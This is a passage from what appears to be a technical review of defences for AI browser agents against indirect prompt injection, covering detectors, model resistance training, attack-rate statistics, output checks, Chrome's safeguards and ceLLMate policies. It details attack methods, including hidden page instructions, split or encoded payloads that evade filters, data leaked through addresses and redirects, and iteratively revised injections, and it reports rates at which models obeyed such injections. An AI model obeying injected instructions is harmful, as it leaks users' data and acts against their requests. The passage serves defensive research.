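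The pairing helps with training. If a detector learns from attacked pages and clean pages collected separately, it may learn that attacked pages tend to be forum threads, say, instead of learning to recognise injections. Two copies of one page have the same topic, layout and harmless instructions, so only the injection can explain a difference in their labels. For an attacked page $x^+$ and its clean copy $x^-$, training minimises

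$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{BCE}(f(x^+),1)+\mathrm{BCE}(f(x^-),0)\right]+\lambda\,\mathrm{Softplus}\left(m-f(x^+)+f(x^-)\right)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the detector's score for a page, and a higher score means a more suspicious page. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the standard penalty for a wrong or uncertain classification, applied to each page separately. The softplus term compares the two copies. It is large when the attacked page's score does not exceed the clean page's by at least the margin $m$, and it shrinks smoothly towards zero as the gap grows. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this comparison.

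The result is BrowseSafe-Guard, a pair of detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. Each has 0.8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The text detector slides a window of 512 tokens (word fragments) along the page and uses the highest window score as the page's score. This is the any-chunk rule again, but the windows overlap, so an attacker gains less by splitting an instruction across a boundary.

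The benchmark is probably kinder to detectors than the web is. An injection could enter it only if a classifier or a list of phrases had picked it out and several models had then agreed, so attacks that fooled all of them are missing. The researchers also discarded pairs whose clean copy kept looking suspicious to a model, which removes some of the honest pages most likely to cause false alarms. And the benchmark says little about sanitising, because each injection was meant to be visible in the screenshot. (The labels still place 246 injections in HTML comments, which no screenshot shows, so either those labels are out of date or the check missed some.)

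### Detection by page view

Chen and colleagues tested BrowseSafe-Guard on 9,175 pairs kept out of training. They compared it with 16 other models, nearly all of them general-purpose models given written instructions but no special training. The table gives selected results for text, with false-positive rates in brackets. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of attacks caught) and precision (the share of flags that are correct).

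| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 (1.35%) | 93.26 (7.40%) | 92.98 (5.77%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 (14.32%) | 91.30 (15.10%) | 91.55 (13.82%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 (20.99%) | 88.96 (21.21%) | 89.67 (19.13%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 (25.32%) | 89.54 (20.98%) | 87.44 (27.64%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 (4.03%) | 84.89 (3.77%) | 84.44 (4.84%) |

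GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, had the best F1 of the models without special training, but it flagged about one clean page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 raised far fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. The small detector beat both on F1 and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 or more for the frontier models.

Perplexity, which sells the Comet browser, built both the benchmark and the winning detector. It trained the detector on pages from the same collection as the test, but gave the competing models only a prompt that its researchers had written for BrowseSafe. The comparison shows that a small trained detector can do this job well, but not that BrowseSafe-Guard would beat another company's trained detector or score 98 on pages someone else had collected.

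BrowseSafe-Guard also did much worse on Markdown than on HTML, with more than five times as many false alarms, although both views contained the whole injection. Markup probably helps by giving clues about where text came from. Chen and colleagues found that recall on Markdown dropped by about 14 to 16 points for subtler attacks, such as text that tries to override the user's preferences, but by only 4 points for an explicit order to ignore previous instructions. HTML may also contain traces of how the researchers inserted the injections, which a detector could learn and which real pages would lack.

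On screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard reached an F1 of 93.32 with a false positive rate of 6.08%. The best of the four other models tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had an F1 of 78.70 and a false positive rate of 28.08%. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 78.43 on its best text view to 37.53 on screenshots. None of the four was a frontier model, so it is unclear how well one such as GPT-6 Astra would do on images.

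All these scores are for fixed injections. Attackers who revise their wording after each failure get past the detector far more often.

### How many flags are real

In the test, half the pages were hostile. On the web very few are, and this changes what a flag means. The calculation needs the detector's recall, which follows from the published figures. When attacked and clean pages are equal in number, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ give

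$$F_1=\frac{2r}{1+r+f}$$

With an F1 of 0.9829 and $f$ of 0.0135, the HTML detector's recall comes to about 0.979.

Suppose that one page in 1,000 is hostile and the agent's users visit a million pages. The detector catches 979 of the 1,000 hostile pages, but it also flags 1.35% of the 999,000 clean ones, or about 13,490. Only about 7% of the flagged pages are therefore hostile. On Markdown, the same calculation gives just over 1%.

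Perplexity's data suggest that such figures are realistic. The classifier behind the benchmark flagged about 603,000 pages, and the six-vote check of those pages and the phrase matches confirmed 58,036 as attacks. Even if the classifier had flagged every confirmed page, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct. The voting models may have rejected some real attacks, but hardly enough to raise that share much.

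Even one in 1,000 may be too high. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion addresses they searched, or about eight per million. At that rate, only about one flag in 1,700 would be real. Their count is a lower bound, because it covers only known phrases in text and largely misses pages behind a login. But many of the injections they found were attempts by site owners to stop AI systems from copying their content or to identify bots, rather than attacks on users.

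Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes Google as finding 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. But hostile pages are so rare that a 32% rise in their number raises the share of flagged pages that are actually hostile only from one in 1,700 to one in 1,300.

The detector is still useful because it catches about 98% of the attacks in the test, however rare attacks are on the web. But most of its flags will be false alarms, so the response to a flag has to cause little disruption.

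### Blocking, warning or escalating

Blocking every flagged page can disrupt tasks that visit many pages. If errors are independent, a task that reads 20 clean pages has a 24% chance of at least one false alarm at the HTML rate, and a 79% chance at the Markdown rate. When Chen and colleagues put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent that read Markdown, the share of tasks completed on pages with no attack fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

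Skipping flagged pages is acceptable for a pipeline that collects prices from thousands of shops, because each false alarm loses only one record, but a user filing an insurance claim needs the insurer's page.

Warning the user lets the task continue, but if one page in 1,000 is hostile, about 93 of every 100 warnings would be false. People who get that many false warnings learn to dismiss them, and will probably dismiss the real ones too.

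Builders can also raise the detector's threshold for flagging text. At one higher setting, its false-positive rate on Markdown falls from 7.40% to 0.88%, and the share of flags that are real attacks rises from about 1% to about 9%. However, the detector misses about 16% of attacks instead of 6%.

Escalating is usually better. A cheap detector scans every page and sends only the ones it flags to a slower model or a person. In the HTML example it flags about 1.4% of pages, so the slower model costs about a seventieth of what it would cost to run on every page. If GPT-6 Astra checked the flagged pages and its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would keep 945 of the 979 real attacks and leave about 1,930 false alarms, so about a third of the remaining flags would be real. The true share is probably lower, because a harmless page that one detector wrongly flags is more likely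 than average to be wrongly flagged by another.

When Google looked for injections in an archive of the web, it first searched for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to weed out false positives, according to SecurityWeek. Zhang and colleagues propose sending only borderline cases to a slower model. If that model lets a page through, they suggest passing any remaining uncertainty to the checks on the agent's later actions. The agent could then keep reading, and the harness could be stricter about anything the agent tries to send. This seems the most sensible use of a flag in a consumer browser, since a false alarm may then have no effect on the user.

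### Before the model reads, or alongside it

A filter can stop an attack only if it finishes before the agent acts. The simplest way to ensure this is to scan each page before the model reads it. BrowseSafe-Guard takes 80 to 213 milliseconds per page of text, which is tolerable, but scanning with a slow reasoning model would make the browser frustrating to use.

According to Parker, Chrome instead runs the classifier while the model plans its next step, and blocks actions based on content that the classifier has flagged. Planning takes seconds, so the scan adds almost no delay. Sanitising and marking cannot run in parallel with planning, because they change what the model reads.

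In the parallel arrangement, the model has already read the hostile text when the filter's verdict arrives. The harness has to stop the pending action, remove the page from the agent's context and discard whatever the model planned after reading it, as BrowseSafe's placeholder is meant to ensure. Otherwise the text can still influence the next step. The harness should hold answers as well as actions until the verdict arrives, because an attacker who only wants the agent to recommend a certain brand of headphones doesn't need it to click anything.

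In either arrangement, the filter must scan the same content that the model reads. If the filter scans HTML and the model reads a screenshot, an attacker can put the instruction in an image. BrowseSafe does not cover images. A filter that downloads its own copy of the page is also unsafe, because a hostile site can serve a clean page to the filter and a malicious one to the agent.

### Content that changes after the scan

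A web page can change between an agent's observation and its action. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on pages where a button moved, a price rose or a login code expired in that interval. All ten failed on at least one kind of change, and a warning in the prompt did not help.

A monitor inside the page did help. It records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model plans, and the harness checks the record just before acting. If anything relevant has changed, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user. This stopped the failure in all 14 test cases and shortened the period in which a page could change unnoticed from about ten seconds to about 0.13 seconds. However, harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, also cancel actions.

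Jiang and colleagues excluded prompt injection from their study, but their method applies fairly directly to filters. A harness that gives the same snapshot to both the filter and the model is safe from text that appears later, because neither receives it. But if the harness skips scanning the next snapshot because it has already scanned that address, an attacker can show a clean page first and add the instruction a few seconds later. The filter's verdict should therefore apply to a single snapshot, not to an address. A monitor like theirs could respond to a page change by triggering a new scan instead of cancelling the action.

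The monitor inspects frames from the page's own origin but not those from other origins, which hold most advertisements. An advertising frame can load new text without changing the page around it, so the harness has to either withhold such frames or capture and scan their contents at every step.

The same applies to everything the agent reads through tools. Zhang and colleagues flag tools that read emails, calendar entries and files, but generally not tools that only compute, on the assumption that these add nothing from outside. That assumption fails when the input is hostile. An attacker could post an encoded instruction that the classifier doesn't recognise, along with a harmless-looking suggestion to decode it. If the agent runs an unflagged decoding tool, it receives the instruction in plain text without any scan. To prevent this, the harness has to scan the output of any tool that has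 processed outside content.

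## The model's own resistance to injected instructions

Filters miss some attacks, and blocking a page can leave the user's task unfinished. Builders therefore also want a model that can read a hostile page and continue with the user's task. This trained tendency is called model resistance. A resistant model that reads the headphone review compares the headphones, perhaps mentions that one review contained odd instructions, and leaves the order history alone.

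### Recognising an attack and ignoring it

A model that can detect an injection when asked often still follows it while working on a task. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same attacked pages in two separate tests. In one, the model had to say whether the page contained an injection. In the other, it worked as a browser agent on a user's task. The models followed the injection in 11,035 task runs, and in 74% of those cases the same model flagged the same page as an attack in the detection test.

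GPT-6 Astra both flagged and followed the injection on 1.6% of pages, GPT-5.5 on 2.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.7%. Models probably do this partly because the detection prompt tells them to look for attacks, while an agent in the middle of a task has no such reminder.

These percentages overstate how often an attacker would have got what they wanted. The model that judged the runs counted any movement towards the injected instruction, even adopting a tone that only the injection had asked for. The prompts also encouraged compliance by telling the agent not to pause for confirmation and, after it had read the page, to complete everything that needed doing, which a model could take as permission to do what the page asked. In a separate test that counted only attacks that reached their full goal, unchanged injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on about 2% of tasks.

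A model can also resist an attack without recognising it, because the injected instruction is unrelated to the task. Builders therefore have to measure resistance directly, by running the agent on pages that contain injected instructions.

### How developers train resistance

Developers can teach a model whose instructions take priority by training it on examples in which instructions conflict and rewarding it for obeying the more authoritative source. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places system and developer instructions above the user's and treats third-party content as an attack if it tries to redirect the agent beyond the user's request.

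Ranking instructions by source is not enough for a browser, because legitimate pages also contain instructions. The model has to learn which of those instructions serve the user's request.

Fine-tuning on pages that contain injected instructions can teach a model to ignore them. SecAlign does this with preference optimisation. Each training example has an input containing an injection and two responses, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second. The model may still obey new styles of attack that don't resemble those in its training data.

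Reinforcement learning rewards the model according to what it does. Anthropic places injections in simulated web content during training and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when the instructions sound authoritative or urgent. OpenAI trains against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for injections that work, so training is not limited to a fixed list of attacks.

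The training reward should cover more than refusal. Otherwise, a model could earn it by abandoning every suspicious page, and anyone could then stop an agent's work by posting a suspicious comment. OpenAI says its training is meant to preserve the model's ability to finish legitimate tasks.

Marking techniques such as spotlighting only label the page's text as untrusted, so their effect depends on how the model responds to the label. It therefore makes sense to train the model on pages marked the same way as those it will read in use.

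### Attack rates that developers report

In late 2025, Anthropic reported how often attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in its Chrome extension, with and without safeguards. An automated attacker tried and combined known techniques, making 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The extension's original safeguards lowered this only to 7.6%, but improved classifiers and a better response to what they detected lowered it to 1.4%. The same improvements lowered the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 1.9%.

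Anthropic counted these rates per attack, so they don't show how many environments the attacker eventually breached. With 100 attempts in each environment, a 1.4% rate means an average of 1.4 successes per environment. Those successes could all have come from a few weak environments, or the attacker could have breached nearly every environment at least once.

Later tests used human attackers. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic had professional red-teamers attack Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments held out from training. It put the hijack rate before safeguards engaged at 31%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, across 129 browser scenarios.

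Training probably does not account for the whole drop. The Decoder describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, which suggests that the safeguards were on. However, Anthropic says that Opus 5's largest improvement over Opus 4.8 in its agent safety tests was in resistance to injection, including in browsers. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but a true rate as high as 2.3% would produce it one time in 20. More recently, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model on an external injection benchmark.

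In OpenAI's closest equivalent to a browser test, GPT-6 Astra had a browsing task and access to a simulated message board filled with improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed them in 52% of runs. This is a large improvement, but the test covered only one kind of scenario, which OpenAI had designed to provoke failures.

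OpenAI also reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections from GPT-Red, up from 96.23%. This is an average over individual queries, so an attacker who can make many queries has a better than 0.21% chance of succeeding at least once. Because OpenAI also trained Astra with GPT-Red, the score may be a poor guide to how well Astra resists other attackers.

The security firm Gray Swan provided a more independent check with 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions, covering coding, tool use and computer use. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in a scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The Decoder reports 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, but the two tests may have used different attacks or safeguards.

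### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P(n)=1-(1-p)^n$$

Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. These figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark that isn't specific to browsers. If each of the 100 attempts independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be $1-(1-0.001)^{100}$, or about 9.5%.

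The observed figure can be lower because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Suppose that 92% of scenarios are impossible to breach and that each attempt on the remaining 8% succeeds 1.25% of the time. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts at each scenario the attacker has breached only 5.7% of them. More attempts don't help in the impossible scenarios, and many of the later successes are in scenarios the attacker has already breached. At the extreme, if every attempt succeeds in one scenario in 1,000 and fails in the rest, the total stays at 0.1% however many attempts the attacker makes.

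An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, which raises the chance of at least one success. If the chance per attempt starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 46%.

The Opus 4.7 figures are too coarse to show either effect. "About 0.1%" could be a rounded 0.055%, and at that rate 100 independent attempts would have a 5.4% chance of at least one success, in line with what Anthropic observed. Results for the older Opus 4.5 are more informative. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would be 38% within ten and 99% within 100, so some scenarios must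 have been much harder than others.

Repeated attempts can also get past the added safeguards. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts, so a success rate from one setting is a poor guide to another.

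### BrowseSafe-Adapt: revising the attack after each failure

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of adaptation with BrowseSafe-Adapt, which attacks browser agents automatically. They tested seven models on 1,024 tasks from their benchmark, with no detector in front of the agent. Each task has a page, a user request, an injection and a goal for the attacker. The attacker gets up to 64 attempts, each a complete run of the agent on the attacked page.

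The first attempt uses the injection unchanged. If it fails, a verifier reports which parts of the goal the attack missed, and a critic model examines the run to work out why. Another model then rewrites the injection. It can change the wording, formatting or position, but not the user's request or the rest of the page. It also keeps an archive of earlier attempts grouped by strategy, so that it doesn't use all its attempts on small variations of one idea. The sandbox returns to its starting state before each run, and the search stops at the first success.

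The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded. The third column, calculated from the second, gives the percentage to expect if all 64 attempts were independent and no more effective than the original injection.

| Model | Unchanged injection | 64 independent attempts (calculated) | Up to 64 revised attempts | Revised, answer-only goals | Revised, state-changing goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
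| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05 | 73 | 30.66 | 40.57 | 7.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 27 | 65.23 | 81.43 | 28.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 32 | 78.81 | 86.00 | 59.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93 | 85 | 92.87 | 96.86 | 83.51 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00 | 93 | 93.55 | 98.00 | 82.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93 | 85 | 95.02 | 96.86 | 90.03 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59 | 32 | 95.41 | 97.00 | 91.41 |

Results on unchanged injections don't reliably predict how well a model resists a persistent attacker. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look almost equally safe in the second column, but revised attacks succeeded on 65% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 95% against Kimi K2. Both rates are far above the calculated ones, so revision made the attacks much more effective. Sonnet 5 did worse than both models on unchanged injections but had the best score on revised ones. The success rate of revised attacks against it was well below the calculated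 73%, which suggests that many tasks had no successful attack however the injection was rewritten.

The models were vulnerable on largely the same tasks. Attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven models, on about 314 tasks, and on 284 of those they also succeeded against the other six.

Attack success also depends on the attacker's goal. An answer-only goal requires the agent only to tell its user something, such as to buy a certain brand of headphones. A state-changing goal requires it to alter something in the application, for instance by sending a message. About 70% of the tasks had answer-only goals, so the overall rates mostly reflect those. Against Sonnet 5, the attacker reached 41% of answer-only goals and 8% of state-changing ones. Developers may have trained the stronger models to be more careful about taking actions than about what they tell users, or state-changing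 goals may require the attacker to get more steps right. Against each of the five weaker models, even state-changing attacks succeeded at least 59% of the time.

The test favours the attacker in one respect, because the attacker can tune the injection to a known request. The stranger writing the headphone review can guess that readers are comparing headphones, but doesn't know exactly what they asked or what else is in the agent's context. The test also did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may well do better.

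However, an attacker who needs dozens of attempts can subscribe to the same product, test injections on their own account until one works, and only then post it. Victims would not see the failed attempts, and the developer might find them hard to tell from ordinary use. An injection that works in testing may still fail against another user's request, so the risk to a victim lies somewhere between the single-attempt success rate and the adaptive one.

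### How far to rely on it

The best argument for relying on the model is that it can make judgments nobody knows how to write as rules. For example, a model that has read the user's correspondence with a hotel has some chance of telling whether a request for a passport number is genuine. Resistance also needs no list of approved sites and doesn't block honest pages.

The results have also improved quickly. Boris Cherny of Anthropic says that Opus 5 is very hard to inject successfully, and that this excites him more than its other scores (quoted on a programmer's blog, Willison 2026). If a model obeys one injection in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the other layers have far fewer attacks to stop.

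The case against relying on the model's resistance is that a measured attack success rate does not limit how often future attacks will succeed. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". Training makes the model less likely to follow injections that resemble the ones developers tried, but it does not restore that boundary. A rule that keeps the agent out of webmail holds even against injections nobody has thought of yet, provided that the harness enforces it correctly. A success rate of zero in 129 scenarios gives no such assurance, because attackers can try scenarios that were not tested.

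Fixed rules can also fail to limit harm. Claude Cowork's allowlist worked as designed, and the user's files still left through an approved address. This is a good reason to want the model to resist injected instructions as well, but it does not make that resistance dependable. Even an attack success rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 successes in a million attacks, and a single success may be enough to empty a bank account. Anthropic, which has some of the best published results, says that protection in the model will never be fully effective and cannot be the only defence.

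The harness can back up the model's resistance when an injected instruction targets the agent's actions, because it can restrict what the agent reaches or refuse what the agent proposes. If the attack only aims to change an answer, such as a headphone recommendation, the model's resistance is often the only protection left once the filters have missed the attack. The adaptive attacker reached 41% of these answer-only goals even against the most resistant model tested.

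## Output checks: stopping a harmful action before it runs

An output check inspects an action the model proposes before the harness carries it out, and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. It can stop a harmful action even when the model has followed an injected instruction that every filter missed, because it evaluates the action and doesn't have to recognise the text that caused it.

### What counts as output

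An agent's outputs include clicks, typed text, form submissions, navigations to new addresses, calls to other tools (such as one that sends email), and its final answer to the user.

On a page that an attacker controls, the check has to run before the agent types into a form. Checking only when the agent submits the form is too late, because the page's scripts can read a text box while the agent fills it in and send the contents away immediately. The check also needs information about what the action does, since a click on element 39 might open a menu or delete an account, depending on the page.

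The final answer is the easiest output to inspect, but inspecting it shows little about what the agent did along the way. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a simple web-page summariser. The assistant automatically fetched any page the user mentioned and put its text in the model's context, which also held a secret access key. The page contained an instruction to make a web request containing the key before answering.

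The eBay researchers hid the instruction in the page's title, metadata, body or link text. They delivered the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the key whole or in four fragments. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs, while a server standing in for the attacker's recorded what arrived. The assistant contacted that server in 423 runs, or 88%. In 95% of these successful attacks, the final answer looked harmless. In 120 runs on clean pages, the assistant never contacted the server.

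The 88% is a poor guide to current products. The model was small (Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters), its system prompt contained little besides the format for tool calls, and the key was in plain view. The 95% probably applies more widely, because an attacker who wants the key has no reason to spoil the summary. A harness that checks only the final answer would miss nearly all attacks of this kind.

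### Addresses that carry data

The assistant leaked the key just by loading an address. To fetch a page, a browser sends the server the path and any parameters in the page's address. If an agent loads attacker.example/log?card=1234, the attacker's server receives 1234 and can record it. The attack succeeds even if the server replies with an error, so the harness has to check an address before loading it.

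Software that loads addresses automatically can also leak data. If a product displays images in the agent's answers, an injected instruction can get the model to include an image whose address contains private data. The product sends out that data when it tries to display the image, even if the user clicks nothing.

A check on the destination alone can miss such leaks, because an approved server may pass the data on or store it where the attacker can read it. The Claude Cowork upload went through an approved address. Lan and colleagues also point to open redirects, which are pages on legitimate sites that forward visitors to any address given in the link. The first address passes the check and the redirect then takes the data to the attacker, so the harness has to check every address in the chain.

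Checking the content of requests is hard. The researchers tried a filter for words such as "secret" and "password", and another for long values that look random, as access keys usually do. Nothing leaked in 30 runs with either filter, but the word filter blocked something in only 23% of runs and the randomness filter in none, so something else must have stopped the remaining leaks. The sample key printed in the paper also has an entropy of about 3.8 bits per character, below the randomness filter's blocking threshold of 4.0.

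Splitting the key would probably defeat both filters, because a fragment such as "SECR" contains none of the listed words and the randomness filter ignores values of ten characters or fewer. But splitting also makes the attack less reliable. At least one request reached the attacker's server in 60 to 90% of runs with a split key, depending on the set-up, compared with 97 to 100% with a whole key. A harness would have to compare requests across the whole session to catch fragments.

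The clearest result was that a fixed list of permitted domains stopped every attack, while warnings in the prompt and marks around the page's text, used together, still let 57% through. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen an attacker's domain that no sensible list would include.

### The checks in Chrome's design

Google's design for Chrome's agent, which Parker described in December 2025, combines several output checks. After the main model plans a step, a second model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the proposed action serves the user's goal. The critic receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered page content, so a hostile page cannot give it instructions directly. If the critic vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the main model, which can try another plan or, after repeated failures, return control to the user.

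In the headphone example, the critic would probably veto opening the mailbox, because comparing headphones doesn't involve email. The hotel example is harder, because the user asked for a reply and the agent proposes to send one. Parker doesn't say whether the metadata include the text of the message. Without it, the critic can't detect an added passport number. But including it would give the attacker an indirect way to influence the critic, because injected instructions can shape what the main model writes. The two models may also make the same mistakes, since both are built on Gemini.

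The next check limits where the agent may act. For each session, the design keeps one set of origins that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. If a user wants ingredients from a recipe site added to a basket at a grocer, the recipe site can be read-only and the grocer writable. The gating function must approve each new origin. The design similarly sorts calls to other tools into reads and writes.

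Origin sets limit where data can go, but they don't control what the agent does on a writable origin. In the headphone task, the webmail site should be in neither set, so the agent couldn't send the stranger's email. But the shop has to be writable because the agent needs to click on it, and its order history and reviews share an origin. An injected instruction to post the order history as a public review would therefore pass this check, and only the critic or a confirmation prompt could stop it.

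If the main model writes a web address itself, a deterministic check allows the address only if it is already known and public. The check covers the whole address, so it is stricter than one that covers only the domain. An address ending in a stolen card number would almost certainly be new, so Chrome would block it. It makes sense to apply this check specifically to addresses the model writes, because an attacker who puts a link on a page usually doesn't know the user's secrets and so cannot include them.

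An attacker might still leak data slowly through addresses that pass. Suppose the attacker has ten public pages on one site, one for each digit. An agent could reveal a six-digit login code by visiting the pages in the order of its digits. Each visit to one of $n$ such pages can carry $\log_2 n$ bits. Every address involved is known and public, so the critic or the origin sets would have to stop this.

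The last check is user confirmation. Chrome prompts the user for sites on the sensitive list, such as banks and medical sites, and before its agent signs in with Google's password manager, whose stored passwords the model cannot access directly. It is also meant to ask before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions. This rule is less dependable than the list because the software has to recognise that an action is consequential. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before such actions.

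### What Google has released

Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported the launch of the agent, auto browse, on 28 January 2026. Parker noted that the origin check at first tracked only the writable set, so it did not separately limit what the agent read. This fits Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests from January and February, in which Chrome's agent read frames from other origins.

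In August 2026 Google described the critic as part of auto browse. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) adds that the agent stops before finalising a contract, submitting a financial transaction or sending a mass email. Chrome's history marks background pages that the agent visited, and companies can apply their data-loss rules to agents as well as employees. Berschadski also says Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to the task, but doesn't mention a separate set of readable origins.

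In Chrome's public source code (Chromium, 2025), the browser checks a navigation first against the employer's policy, if there is one, and then against fixed lists of allowed and blocked addresses. If these don't decide the outcome, the browser allows navigation within the same origin and compares any other destination with the list of sensitive sites. For a sensitive site, it asks the user. For any other site, it checks whether the origin has already been approved for the task. If not, it may ask Google's server or the user about it.

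The default settings published by Chromium (2025) turn on prompts for sensitive sites but turn off the check on new origins, so the agent can go to a new origin unless another rule blocks it. Comments in Chromium's code also describe a "dark launch" mode, in which the browser asks the server about new origins but only logs the answer. Google can change such settings remotely, so the defaults don't show which checks users have.

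The public code contains little sign of a readable set. A header file from Chromium (2025) declares a function for adding writable origins but none for readable ones. The closest thing is an option in Chromium's settings to redact frames from other sites in screenshots, but it is part of a screenshot feature that is off by default. Google could enforce a readable set on its servers, where outsiders cannot inspect the code, but these sources don't show that it has shipped one.

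The navigation check in Chromium's code also applies only when the whole page navigates. If the agent types private data into a hostile page, the page's script can send that data away in the background without triggering the check. The protection has to come earlier, from the decision whether to let the agent type on that origin.

### ceLLMate: rules for what a request does

If the agent has to click on a shop's site to do its task, Chrome's origin sets cannot stop it from posting there too. *ceLLMate*, the sandbox that checks an agent's web requests against a policy, can let the agent read the shop's pages while forbidding it to post on them.

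Rules about clicks would not work well, because the same click does different things on different pages. Rules about navigation commands are easy to get around. When the researchers stopped an agent from navigating directly to a site, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. But whichever buttons the agent uses to place an order, the browser sends the shop's server much the same HTTP request, the standard message a browser uses to fetch or submit something.

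*ceLLMate*'s agent sitemap names these requests. In the Amazon example, a request to fetch the cart page is called ViewCart, and a request that submits the final order is called PlaceOrder. A policy uses these names to set rules, so it might allow ViewCart but allow PlaceOrder only if the total is at most $50. The order request doesn't contain the total, so the software reads it from the checkout page beforehand and keeps it until the request is sent. An agent could get around the limit by placing two orders for $49, so a policy can also cap the number of orders.

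Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and predicts which sites the task needs. For each site, it picks the smallest set of ready-made policies that covers the task. The user reviews the choice, and the policies stay fixed until the user changes them. Because this model never reads web pages, injected text cannot cause it to grant more permissions. However, the user has to name the site. A request to "purchase a coffee maker" gets no permissions because it names no site.

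The researchers tested how accurately models choose policies for 209 tasks involving shopping, travel and software development sites. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 picked exactly the right policies in at least 94% of tasks in every category. They were less reliable on the 32 shopping tasks where they also had to fill in details such as a price limit, getting everything right 81 to 97% of the time. Sometimes they granted too few permissions for the task to be completed, and sometimes they granted permissions that the task did not need and an attacker could use.

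The researchers then tested whether the policies stop attacks on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. They wrote by hand a sitemap covering 51 of its functions. They took the user's tasks, commenting on an issue or upvoting it, from an existing benchmark called WASP. WASP's injections were too weak for a useful test, succeeding less than 17% of the time against every model tried, so the researchers wrote 12 scripts that carried out the attacker's goals directly, such as deleting a project or creating an access token. The scripts simulate an agent that obeys the attacker completely, and *ceLLMate* blocked all 12.

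This shows that the enforcement works even when the model doesn't resist the attack. But we can't infer from it what share of real attacks the system would stop, because all 12 scripts needed an action that the policy forbade. The evaluation left out WASP's attacks on Reddit, which mostly involve getting the agent to post harmful comments, and a policy that allows comments cannot stop those.

*ceLLMate* adds a small delay. A series of 11 page loads took 13.9 seconds without it and 14.9 to 16.0 seconds with it, depending on the size of the sitemap. Writing the sitemaps is a bigger obstacle. An operator could reasonably write them for a pipeline that visits three sites, but a consumer browser needs them for a large part of the web. The researchers hope that websites will publish and maintain their own. Where a sitemap is incomplete, the agent is no safer than before. The system also doesn't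 inspect WebSocket connections, which many sites use for live updates.

### User confirmation and its miss rate

When neither a rule nor a model can determine whether an action is safe, the harness can ask the user. Like every other layer, users will miss some harmful actions. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that they paid less attention to each prompt as they received more of them.

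The 93% is not itself the miss rate, because nearly all of those prompts were presumably for legitimate actions that users were right to approve. Suppose that a share $q$ of prompts come from attacks, and that users approve legitimate actions at rate $a$ and harmful ones at rate $m$. The overall approval rate is then

$$(1-q)\,a+q\,m$$

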